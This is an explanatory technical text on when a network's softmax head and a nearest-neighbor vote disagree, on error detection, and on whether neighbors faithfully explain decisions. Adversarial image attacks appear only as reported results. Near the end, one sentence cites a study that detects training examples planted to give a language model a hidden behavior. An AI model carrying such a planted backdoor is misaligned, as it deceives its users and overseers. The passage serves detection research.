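The head and the vote draw somewhat different boundaries, so an input between the two boundaries gets two answers. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) compares the vote with the Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal rule that always picks the most probable class for an input. Under some technical assumptions, the vote is very likely to match this rule except in a band around the rule's boundary. The band gets wider if the neighbors can be farther from the input. If the softmax head also follows the ideal rule outside a band of its own, the head and the vote can disagree only inside one of the bands.

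A divided vote supports this reading, but a unanimous one doesn't rule it out. In the earlier six-point example, the head assigned A a probability of 0.55, while all three nearest neighbors belonged to B.

The simplest way to check whether the softmax decision was close is to compare the gap between the two highest logits with the same gap for ordinary inputs. Another way is to change the input slightly and see whether the decision flips. If it does, the original gap was no larger than the amount the change moved it. The result of this second test doesn't depend on the scale of the head's weights, as the softmax probabilities do.

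But checking whether a decision stays the same under repeated small changes appears to add little to the softmax probabilities for ordinary images. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measures error detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen mistake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct decision. Guessing gives 0.5. Softmax confidence, the highest softmax probability, reached 0.876 for image classifiers built on frozen networks. A score based on consistency under small changes was 0.057 lower. Among decisions with a probability of at least 0.90, the consistency score reached 0.692, while the margin between the top two classes reached 0.773 and takes much less computation.

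*NObSP* proposes that an input probably lies in a highly ambiguous region if the share of its neighbors from the predicted class is close to one divided by the number of classes. With 200 classes and eight neighbors, though, the expected share under complete ambiguity is 0.005, while the smallest nonzero share is 0.125. Such a small share can't distinguish an ambiguous input from one whose neighbors all belong to another class, so the full list of neighbor labels is more informative.

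### An input unlike the training data

The vote and the head can agree completely on an input that resembles nothing in the training set, because a neighbor search always returns neighbors, however far away they are. Suppose the six-point example is given a new input at (30, 5). Its three nearest neighbors all belong to A, and the head also chooses A with near certainty. But the closest training example is 24 units away, while the six examples all lie within about six units of one another.

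Papernot and McDaniel tested two of their networks on unfamiliar images. The table compares average softmax confidence with average credibility, which is based on the neighbors' labels at every layer.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45 degrees | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles | 52% | 15% |
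| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45 degrees | 33% | 18% |

Credibility was always lower than softmax confidence, but the two columns use different scales. On ordinary inputs, credibility should average about 50% or more, because the true class's p-value is roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and ties raise the average. Softmax confidence on ordinary test images was nearly always above 80%. Both measures therefore fell sharply on unfamiliar images, and credibility fell proportionally more. These averages don't show how often the neighbor vote and the softmax chose different classes.

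The best way to check whether an input is unfamiliar is to compare its distance from its $k$-th neighbor with the same distance for held-out inputs that the network classified correctly. If the new distance exceeds nearly all of those, the neighbors' labels are weak evidence of the input's class. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* applies a similar rule to the softmax outputs. Its system answers "unknown" when an output is too far from the average output for its class.

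### A deliberately perturbed input

Papernot and McDaniel tested two attacks besides the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel in one step, in the direction that raises the network's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the network and the pooled vote each classified correctly.

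| Attack | MNIST: network | MNIST: vote | SVHN: network | SVHN: vote | GTSRB: network | GTSRB: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.1 | 54.9 | 9.3 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 22.3 |
| BIM | 0.7 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 17.9 | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| CW | 0.7 | 94.4 | 4.7 | 80.5 | 3.0 | 74.5 |

The vote was much better than the network against CW but not against BIM. On the BIM-altered digits, the network was right for 0.7% and the vote for 16.8%, so both were wrong on at least 82.5% of the images. They may well have chosen the same wrong class for many of those images. Papernot and McDaniel suspect that BIM adds some real characteristics of the wrong class to the image, which would also make more of its neighbors come from that class. They also say that most of the vote's mistakes on attacked images had low credibility.

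Agreement between the vote and the head doesn't prove that an input is clean, because an attacker who knows about the vote can target it too. Papernot and McDaniel tried this by altering images until the first layer's representation resembled that of an image from another class. This fooled the vote on 19.6% of the digits and 70.0% of the house numbers, though many of the altered images looked ambiguous to people or clearly showed the new class. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) later introduced a more effective attack on the vote, which weakened the case for using it as a defense.

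When an input has been perturbed, its neighbors often shift from the original class to the wrong one across the layers. Its neighbors in the early layers also have more varied labels than those of unaltered images. But early-layer neighbors often disagree with the network on ordinary photographs too, as in Yadav and Chaudhuri's CIFAR-10 results. A change of class between layers is suspicious only if it is unusual for that dataset, and it matters more if someone had both a motive and an opportunity to alter the input.

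### A learned shortcut

A network learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that happens to accompany a class in the training data. In Rajani and colleagues' examples, the neighbors' votes repeated the network's mistake, so they did not expose the shortcut.

In one pair, a man in brightly colored clothes jumps into the air, and the second sentence correctly states that his feet are off the ground. BERT classified the pair as a contradiction. The four nearest training pairs all mentioned colors and were all labeled "contradiction". LIME, applied here to words instead of image regions, confirmed that BERT was relying on the color words. The vote and the head agreed on a wrong answer, and the shortcut was visible in the neighbors' content rather than their labels.

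Rajani and colleagues then examined BERT after training on additional pairs, which people had made by editing the originals just enough to change the label. BERT now classified the first pair correctly but had picked up a new shortcut, associating the word "not" with contradiction. The word appeared in about 60% of the new training set, up from 37%. BERT's accuracy on entailment pairs containing a negation fell by 10%. For one neutral pair that BERT now called a contradiction, three of the four nearest training pairs were labeled "contradiction", and the fourth was evidently a contradiction mislabeled as "entailment".

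A shortcut can still produce a disagreement if the feature affects the head's output more than it affects the distance. A single coordinate with a large weight can determine which logit is highest while barely affecting which training examples are nearest in a 768-dimensional space.

Removing the suspected feature and running both classifiers again can test this. If the softmax decision changes and the neighbor vote doesn't, the softmax head depended on the feature more than the vote did. Wallace and colleagues do this systematically for text by deleting one word at a time and measuring the drop in conformity, the share of neighbors that belong to the predicted class. On SNLI, "nobody" was the most important word every time it appeared in a contradiction example. Other researchers had already identified it as one of the words that give away the label in this dataset. On film reviews averaging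 20 words, the conformity method highlighted 3.65 words per sentence, compared with 5.79 for the same method using softmax confidence.

Deleting a word can leave an odd sentence that neither classifier handles well. Replacing it with a neutral alternative is usually a better test.

### A product of the search settings

Some disagreements reflect how the neighbor search is set up more than they reflect the input. The layer is the first setting to suspect, followed by a very small number of neighbors and the choice of distance measure.

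Class imbalance biases the vote toward common classes. *kNN Prompting* (2023), which classifies texts by their similarity to labeled examples, tests this by cutting one class's share of the examples from 50% to as little as 1.6%. The larger class dominates the vote because a class with more examples is more likely to have one close to the text being classified. The paper corrects for this by averaging each class's representations into a single point, which gives every class the same weight but turns the neighbor vote into a nearest-mean rule.

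A few training examples, called hubs, can also appear in far more neighbor lists than most, while others, called antihubs, appear in none. *scikit-hubness* (2019), a software package for analyzing this problem, notes that hubs become more common as the number of dimensions grows. A mislabeled hub can cause disagreements on many unrelated inputs. Counting how often each training example appears among the neighbors of others can reveal hubs. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) suggests correcting for hubs in text representations if the skewness (lopsidedness) of these counts is above 3.

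Fast, approximate searches may miss some of the true neighbors. An exact search for a single disputed input computes one distance per training example, which is rarely a burden.

The number of classes also matters. *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification* (2021) shows bird photographs on which a neighbor vote and a linear classifier disagree, and notes that the vote spreads its probability over fewer classes. With 200 species and a limited number of neighbors, most species get no votes, so a lack of votes for the head's choice is weaker evidence than it would be with two classes.

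### Which decision to believe

The accuracies of the two classifiers give a starting point. They are right or wrong together whenever they agree, so any difference in accuracy must come from the disagreements. Let $a_{head}$ and $a_{vote}$ be the accuracies, and $D$ the share of inputs on which the two disagree. If $p_{head}$ and $p_{vote}$ are the shares of those disagreements that each gets right, then

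$$p_{head} - p_{vote} = \frac{a_{head} - a_{vote}}{D}$$

Suppose the head is right on 950 of 1,000 inputs, the vote is right on 940, and they disagree on 40. The head must then be right on ten more of those 40 inputs than the vote. For example, the head might be right on 22 and the vote on 12, with both wrong on the other six. If their overall accuracies are equal, neither is more trustworthy on average when they disagree.

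The vote and the softmax head are often nearly equal in accuracy. Wallace and colleagues compared the head with a pooled vote in ten combinations of text dataset and network. The vote was more accurate in three and the head in seven, and the difference was never more than 0.4 percentage points. When the two disagreed, each must have been right about equally often, unless disagreements were very rare. Under the CW attack, by contrast, the vote was right in nearly all disagreements. Average accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to which one to trust when there is evidence of tampering.

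The balance can also vary between groups of inputs. When RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, had low confidence on a sentence pair, Rajani and colleagues used the vote instead. In a small sample they plotted from HANS, a test set designed to expose shortcuts, the vote corrected some of RoBERTa's mistakes but did slightly worse on much smaller clusters where RoBERTa had been right. A small cluster may have too few similar training examples for the correct label to win the vote.

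### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, designed a score for deciding when to trust a classifier. It uses distances, not votes. The method first removes a fraction of the training examples in each class, those in the sparsest regions, because they may be outliers. It then computes

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

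where the distance to a class is the distance to its nearest remaining example. A score below 1 means that some other class is closer than the predicted one. The score is thus a graded measure of disagreement with a one-neighbor classifier. For the disputed input in the six-point example, the nearest B is 0.86 away and the nearest A is 2.06 away. Without any filtering, the head's choice of A gets a trust score of 0.42.

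Jiang and colleagues prove that, given enough data and well-behaved classes, a sufficiently low score means that the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a sufficiently high score means that it agrees. Even the optimal classifier can be wrong, however. If 60% of the inputs in a region belong to B and 40% to A, it always predicts B there and is wrong 40% of the time. A low score is therefore a sign of an unreasonable decision, but that decision may still be correct.

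On five small tabular datasets, the trust score was consistently better than the classifier's own confidence at identifying both correct and incorrect decisions. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On image datasets, where representations have many more dimensions, the trust score gave little or no improvement. Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative, although their network was right on only 70% of those images and so made many errors that the score could have detected.

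### Using neighbors to catch confident errors

Newer work tests whether neighbors add anything to softmax confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 20 error-detection scores on networks trained on ImageNet. The test images included corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and natural photographs that are hard for networks to classify. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the networks. CANARY is Shin and Kim's own method.

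| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Trust score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| Distance to nearest training images, any class | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

The trust score was worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors on all three networks. Plain neighbor distance was close to chance on two of them, so being far from the training data is a poor sign of error when most test images are unusual.

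Shin and Kim argue that distances between an input and the classes mostly repeat information the softmax head has already used. Measuring distance within the predicted class, rather than to training images of any class, improved a distance score by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax confidence. This weakens the case for using disagreement as a warning sign, since a vote for another class is also information about which class is closer.

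CANARY therefore looks for something else, namely whether the input is typical of its predicted class in ways that the head largely ignores. It works in four steps:

1. Take the last hidden representations of the correctly classified training images and remove the directions in which they vary most (512 of 768 for ViT-B/16). These contain most of the differences between classes.
2. In the directions that remain, measure the distance from the input to its 100th nearest neighbor within the predicted class.
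3. Convert this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images for comparison.
4. Combine the two percentiles, with a weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

CANARY doesn't count votes, and it takes all its neighbors from the predicted class, so it can't show which other class might be right. It matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of 385 combinations of network and test condition, by a measure that adjusts for the network's accuracy. Those combinations are not independent, because 75 of the 77 conditions for each network are corrupted versions of the same photographs. The improvements were also small, less than 0.01 in average AUROC for each network in the table, though they were larger for networks whose softmax confidence was less reliable. These figures cover decisions at every confidence level, so they don't show how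 many of the most confident errors CANARY would catch.

Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY also misses errors when an input is typical of the wrong class, because the input's distance looks normal and the softmax confidence is high. A neighbor vote would probably pick the same wrong class.

Adding a distance to softmax-based scores can even make error detection worse. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured each test image's distance to the mean of its predicted class. Softmax confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.9230, and distance alone 0.8224. Combining confidence with entropy, a measure of how spread out the softmax probabilities are, gave 0.9235. Adding the distance to that combination lowered the AUROC to 0.8814.

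Including the distance also made the system less useful. Gogulapati used 1,000 labeled images to set thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted images below 5%. The system then accepted 84.8% of the test images using entropy alone, compared with 80.6% using the combination that included distance. With only 250 labeled images, that combination couldn't meet the required standard of proof.

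This was one network trained once on one dataset, with no unusual images. How the scores were combined may also explain part of the difference from CANARY. Shin and Kim chose the single weight that gave the best ranking of errors, so they could weight softmax confidence heavily if the distance didn't help. Gogulapati fitted a logistic regression to 1,000 images with only 76 errors, and logistic regression doesn't optimize the ranking directly.

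None of these studies tests a majority-vote disagreement as an alarm, though a trust score below 1 is a similar signal. Their results suggest that such an alarm would add little to softmax confidence on average. A disagreement may still be useful for a single input, because it provides a specific alternative class and examples that a person can inspect.

### Examining a single disagreement

The steps below begin with the search itself, because a faulty search would undermine the later checks.

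1. **Repeat the search.** Use exact distances in the last hidden layer, and try several values of $k$ and both common distance measures. Check whether the winning class is much larger than the others and whether any of the neighbors are hubs. If the vote changes easily, don't read anything into the disagreement.
2. **Compare the distances.** If the neighbors are farther away than they are for almost all correctly classified held-out inputs, neither class has much support. The input should go to a person, whichever class seems more likely.
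3. **Inspect the neighbors' labels.** Recount the votes using the network's predictions, and look at any neighbor whose prediction and label differ. Correct the wrong labels and count again.
4. **Measure the gap between the top two logits.** If it is unusually small and the vote favors the runner-up, the input is probably near a boundary. Both classes should then be reported as plausible.
5. **Compare the layers if tampering is possible.** Look for early neighbors from one class and late neighbors from another, and check whether this pattern is rare among ordinary inputs. If it is, don't rely on the softmax decision, and don't assume that the vote is safe either.
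6. **Test for a shortcut.** Look for a feature that the input shares with training examples of the class the head chose, such as a color word or a ball. Remove or replace it and run both classifiers again.
7. **Consult past disagreements.** If the cause is still unclear, find labeled held-out inputs on which the head and the vote were split between the same two classes, and count how often each was right. If there are too few to count, show a person the nearest examples from both classes, since examples from the predicted class alone tend to make mistakes look convincing.

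## Does agreement make the neighbors a faithful explanation?

A neighbor vote that always matched the softmax decision would perfectly imitate the softmax head, but it might not explain the head. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes fidelity from faithfulness. Fidelity is how closely a stand-in model reproduces the original model's decisions, so the agreement rate measures the neighbor vote's fidelity. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg separate both from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation.

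Low fidelity counts against faithfulness, because a neighbor vote for "dog" can't have produced the head's choice of "fox". But even high fidelity doesn't establish faithfulness, since two different calculations can give the same answer.

### From agreement to explanation

The case for treating the neighbors as an explanation has three steps:

1. The neighbor vote uses the same representation as the softmax head.
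2. The vote returns the same class as the head.
3. Therefore, the neighbors explain why the head chose that class.

The claim about a shared representation is true if the search uses the last hidden layer. The claim about the returned class is true for most inputs, and anyone with access to both outputs can check it for a given input. But the conclusion also needs the premise that two classifiers that start from the same representation and return the same class must have worked in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg call a general version of this premise the model assumption. They find that many studies of faithfulness rely on it, but they don't endorse it.

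A softmax head does not use the neighbors to make its decision, because once training is over, only the neighbor vote needs the training set. If someone relabeled every stored fox example as a dog, the vote would change but the softmax decisions would stay the same.

Conversely, replacing the head's weights can change the decisions while the neighbors stay the same. In the six-point example, the original head puts the input (2.2, 2.0) in class A, but the widest-margin head puts it in B. The three nearest training examples are the same in both cases and all belong to B, so they can't explain both decisions.

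A higher agreement rate wouldn't solve this problem, because other classifiers, such as Cohen and colleagues' support vector machine, also agree with the head. A support vector machine's boundary depends on the training examples closest to it, which may be far from the input. Agreement would therefore support two explanations that point to different training examples.

Complete neural collapse is a partial exception, because the head then assigns each picture to the class with the nearest mean. An accurate explanation would be that the head output "fox" because the picture was nearer to the average fox than to the average dog. But every training fox contributes equally to that average, so this explanation gives no reason to show only the ten nearest foxes.

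### The objection to stand-in models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to explaining any black-box model with a second model. If the second model agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user who can't tell which ones has no reason to trust any of them. This objection is weaker against neighbor votes, because a system can compare the vote with the softmax decision on every input and report each disagreement.

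Rudin also points out that a stand-in can reproduce a model's outputs using different features, which is a problem even when the agreement is perfect. In Rudin's example, most models that predict whether a person will be arrested after leaving prison use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the available data, a stand-in that used race could match the predictions fairly well. It would then explain a prediction by the person's race, which the original model never used. Similarly, a person's nearest neighbors in a hidden layer might all share that person's race, even if the head gives no weight to the coordinates that encode it.

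Rudin suggests calling such stand-ins "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

Defenders of neighbor explanations can reply that the neighbors justify the decision, as similar past cases do for a fraud analyst, without describing how the network made it. But this requires a meaningful measure of similarity. Hüllermeier points out that people who can't understand why two cases count as similar are unlikely to accept one as an explanation for the other. Similarity based on hidden-layer distances is often hard to understand, because nobody chose or named the features being compared.

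Another reply is that the neighbors show which inputs the network represents similarly. This is true by construction, and useful to know because the layers below the head perform most of the computation. The neighbors explain one stage of that computation, but imperfectly, because the distances also include differences that don't affect the head's output.

Jacovi and Goldberg allow for partial explanations of this kind. They argue that any explanation simpler than the model must lose information, so every method will fail a strict test of faithfulness. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness, which may vary between tasks or between groups of inputs. By that standard, the neighbors might explain some decisions well enough, but we can't tell which ones from the agreement rate.

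### Minimal tests of similarity-based explanations

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, set three requirements for explanations that show similar training examples:

- **Model randomization:** If a network with random weights replaces the trained one, the ranking of training examples by similarity should change.
- **Identical class:** The most similar training example should belong to the class that the network predicted.
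- **Identical subclass:** If classes contain distinct subclasses, the most similar example should come from the input's own subclass. To test this, Hanawa and colleagues randomly divided a dataset's original classes into two groups and trained the network to tell the groups apart. A picture of a cat should then have another cat as its nearest example, not a frog that happens to be in the same group.

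Only the randomization test concerns faithfulness. Hanawa and colleagues designed the other two to test plausibility, because people tend to distrust a model whose explanations look illogical. One of these, the identical class test, measures the agreement rate for a single neighbor, so they treat agreement as something that makes an explanation convincing, not as evidence of how the network decides.

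The table shows some of their results. The scores are average success rates over experiments with image, text and tabular data.

| Similarity measure | Randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
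| Cosine similarity over all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine similarity of loss gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The last hidden layer passed the randomization test, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness. The test randomizes the whole network. Randomizing only the softmax head would change neither the last hidden representations nor the ranking of neighbors. Passing shows that the neighbors depend on the layers below the head, but not that they depend on the head.

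Another weakness is that, by the subclass scores, more than a third of the nearest examples in the last hidden layer came from a different original class than the input. Neighbors found from the raw inputs matched the original class about as often. Training a network only to separate two groups does little to keep the cats and frogs within a group apart. In a fully collapsed network, all the training examples of a class would be equally near the input. The vote would match the head almost perfectly, but the choice of which ten foxes to display would be arbitrary.

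The gradient measure did best, but its near-perfect agreement is partly circular. A loss gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on an example. For a single softmax layer applied to $z$, Hanawa and colleagues show that the similarity between two gradients is

$$\cos(r, r')\,\cos(z, z')$$

where $r$ is the list of class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the example's label. The factor $\cos(r, r')$ is never negative when the labels match. With two classes, it is exactly 1 for matching labels and −1 for different ones. A new input has no label, so the method uses the class that the network predicted. As with contribution vectors, the predicted class therefore helps to select neighbors that agree with it.

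### How training examples enter the head's weights

Training examples did determine the head's weights, so one could defend the neighbors as the examples that taught the network to make this decision.

For the last layer, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, derive an exact formula for this influence. It applies if training includes a penalty $\lambda\|W\|^2$ on the head's weights and has reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The head's logit for class $j$ is then a weighted sum over all $n$ training examples:

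$$h_j(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\,\big(z^{(i)}\cdot z\big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial h_j}$$

Here, $z^{(i)}$ is the last hidden representation of training example $i$, and $L_i$ is the loss on that example. At a stationary point, the gradient of the penalty cancels the average gradient of the loss. Solving for $W$ expresses each weight vector as a weighted sum of training representations, and multiplying by $z$ gives the formula. Yeh and colleagues call each term a representer value, which raises the class score if positive and lowers it if negative.

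Each term depends on both the dot product $z^{(i)}\cdot z$ and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$. For cross-entropy loss, the weight of a training fox in the "fox" score is

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - p}{2\lambda n}$$

where $p$ is the probability of "fox" that the head gives that training example. A fox that the network classifies with near certainty therefore has almost no weight, however close it is to the input. The largest weights belong to examples that the network finds difficult.

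Suppose the logit for fox exceeds the logit for dog by $x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two coordinates of a representation. A new input is at (4, 1), and the table compares two training examples labeled fox. The last column omits the common factor $1/(2\lambda n)$.

| Training fox | Distance to the input | Probability of "fox" | Dot product with the input | Contribution to the "fox" score |
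|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4.2, 1) | 0.2 | 0.961 | 17.8 | 0.70 |
| (3, 2.6) | 1.9 | 0.599 | 14.6 | 5.86 |

The second fox is more than nine times as far away as the first but contributes about eight times as much. A neighbor search would rank the first one higher. Typical inputs tend to have typical neighbors, which the network classifies easily, so the nearest examples may often have some of the smallest weights.

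Yeh and colleagues give an example in which representer values revealed more than the predicted class alone. Their network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most reduced the antelope score. These four images contained antelopes, but their labels named other animals in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. The network had apparently learned not to predict "antelope" for images of small antelopes beside a larger animal.

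Representer values also have limitations. For networks trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues fit a new head whose outputs closely match the original's, so the formula is exact only for the new head. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the method covers only the final layer, although the training examples also shaped all the earlier layers. A representer value also doesn't measure the effect of removing an example, because retraining without that example would change the weights of all the other examples.

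### Removing the neighbors and retraining

The most direct test of whether a decision depends on its neighbors is to remove them from the training set and retrain the network. Yadav and Chaudhuri did this for 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, retraining separately for each image and each number of neighbors removed.

| Neighbors removed | MNIST: decisions changed | CIFAR-10: decisions changed | CIFAR-10: images with lower loss after retraining |
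|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 21.2% | 69.8% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 22.8% | 68.8% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 23.4% | 67.2% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 19.5% | 69.7% |

Training a network twice on the same data can change its decisions, because the initial weights and the order of the training images are usually random. Yadav and Chaudhuri didn't retrain any networks on the full training set for comparison. So although the CIFAR-10 figures look like strong evidence that the neighbors matter, we can't tell how many of the changes came from removing them.

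Other features of the results suggest that most of the changes came from retraining. If the neighbors supported the decision, removing 20 should change more decisions than removing one, but removing more neighbors did not consistently change more decisions. With 500 images, the margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points, which is enough to account for the differences between the CIFAR-10 rows. On MNIST, the number of changed decisions ranged only from three to five.

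Removing helpful examples should raise the network's loss on the test image, yet the loss fell for about 70% of the CIFAR-10 images. This may be because the original network came from an unusually poor training run, in which case nearly every comparison with it would show an improvement, whichever images were removed.

Yadav and Chaudhuri also tried removing the examples ranked highest by influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how the loss would change without a given training example. The results were much the same, with 19% to 23% of decisions changing on CIFAR-10. But they tested only 100 images, considered only 1,000 training examples for removal and retrained only the last layer. Influence functions are also a weak baseline for deep networks. Yeh and colleagues found that, for over 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, influence functions assigned exactly zero influence to every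 training example.

*Datamodels* (2022) avoids the retraining problem by averaging over many networks. It trains networks on random subsets of the training data and fits a linear model that uses the list of included training images to predict the result for a test image. It uses this model to find a small set of training images whose removal makes retrained networks misclassify the test image on average.

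For about half of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images was enough to change the network's decision. For 20%, fewer than 40 were enough. The paper also tested selecting images by influence functions, by another gradient method and by distance in a pretrained representation, which picks out nearest neighbors. Even the best of these methods required removing over 600 images to change the decision for 20% of the test images, so removing nearest neighbors took at least 15 times as many removals.

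These results make it unlikely that removing only the nearest image changed the decision in a fifth of Yadav and Chaudhuri's cases, even though the networks were different and the numbers in *Datamodels*, which are generally upper limits, may somewhat overstate how many images must be removed.

The linear model also gives some support for showing similar images. The training images with the largest positive or negative weights consistently looked like the test image, and those with negative weights usually came from other classes. Influential examples thus tend to resemble the input, although many similar examples have little influence.

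### Removing the most frequently retrieved examples

Rajani and colleagues ran a removal experiment on the whole dataset instead of on single decisions. They counted how often the neighbor search retrieved each pair in their small SNLI training set, using 16 neighbors per search. They removed the most frequently retrieved 10% and retrained BERT. Accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points when they removed the same number at random. Raising the share to 30% lowered accuracy by a further 6 points, compared with 4 for random removal. The results are averages over three training runs.

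The random removals provide the control that Yadav and Chaudhuri lacked, and they show that frequently retrieved pairs are more useful for training than most. Rajani and colleagues also conclude that the model's prediction for a specific test example is highly correlated with its neighbors. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it never compares a decision with the neighbors shown for it.

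Suppose one training pair is an especially clear example of a contradiction and appears in hundreds of neighbor lists. If BERT were trained without it, the model might learn a worse general rule and make mistakes on pairs that never had it as a neighbor. The decisions it supposedly explained could all stay the same, and accuracy would still fall.

The same experiment could also test individual explanations if, after removing the frequently retrieved pairs, the researchers grouped the test pairs by how many of their neighbors were removed. If the neighbors matter to particular decisions, the decisions for test pairs that lost the most neighbors should change most often. If decisions change at about the same rate in all groups, the removed pairs were useful in general but don't explain specific decisions.

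### Comparisons with data-attribution methods

Data-attribution methods estimate how much each training example affected a given output. *TRAK* (2023) approximates the network with a linear model around its final weights. It then uses a formula from logistic regression to estimate how the output would change without each training example, and averages the results over several networks.

One experiment compared this method with nearest neighbors on CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, the researchers removed 400 training examples, less than 0.5% of the total, and retrained the model ten times. The table shows the average drop in similarity between the image and its caption.

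| How the removed examples were chosen | Fall in similarity |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.11 |
| TracIn, an older gradient method | No significant change |

The nearest neighbors mattered, but less than a third as much as the examples TRAK chose. For one image, TRAK estimated that the nearest neighbor, a picture of a polar bear, worsened the match between image and caption.

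Another experiment in *TRAK* shows that the examples that seem most relevant aren't always the ones a model depends on. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on short texts and asked it about facts stated in them. Removing the texts chosen by TRAK lowered accuracy by 34%, compared with 12% for removing every text that a benchmark marked as stating the fact and 10% for removing the texts with the most similar wording. The model could usually still answer without the texts that stated the fact, which are the ones a person would pick as the source of the answer.

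*TRAK* also uses rank correlation to measure how well attribution scores predict the outputs of networks trained on random halves of the data. TRAK's correlation was 0.271 on CIFAR-10 and 0.416 on a text classification task, compared with 0.037 and 0.114 for influence functions. The paper reports that TRAK balanced accuracy and compute better than every other method tested, including similarity in the layer before the head. But even TRAK's correlations are modest, so none of these methods fully accounts for which examples mattered.

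Neighbors do better in some other comparisons. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a 2021 study found that simple similarity measures matched influence functions on text classification. This is limited support, because influence functions had weak results in *TRAK*. The 2026 paper also describes the wider evidence as conflicting, since simple word matching beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

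*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) gives a reason to expect mixed results. Gradient methods are meant to simulate how training changed the model, whereas similarity between representations has no direct connection to training. Similarity does have the advantage of needing less storage, because a representation is much smaller than a full gradient, which has as many numbers as the model has weights.

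*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests whether attribution methods can find training examples that someone planted to give a language model a hidden behavior. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, representation similarity achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.258, compared with 0.105 for random guessing. But its performance was very inconsistent, with a spread of ±0.235.

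In the same test, gradient similarity's score depended on which output it was used to explain, ranging from 0.089 for the loss on the model's written explanation to 0.296 for the margin between possible answers. Representation similarity gives only one ranking of training examples for each input, whether the question is why the model chose an answer, why it rejected another or why it was confident.

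Neighbors and gradients often point to different training examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Between hidden-state similarity and gradient methods, the predictions were right at most 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The study didn't retrain any models without the selected documents, so it can't show which method was more accurate. The tasks involved text generation, and they caution that classification may be different.

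### Predicting decisions on related inputs

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's income, someone who knows this should be better at predicting the model's decision if the income were higher.

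Mayne and colleagues measure this by asking an observer to predict the model's decision on a related input, first without the explanation and then with it. The observer knows the original decision in both cases. If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ is the accuracy with it, the score is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

This score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves. An increase from 80% to 84% gives a score of 0.2. Mayne and colleagues used the score to evaluate written explanations that 18 language models gave for their own decisions, with other language models as observers. The explanations achieved 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, although 5% to 15% of them led every observer to the wrong prediction.

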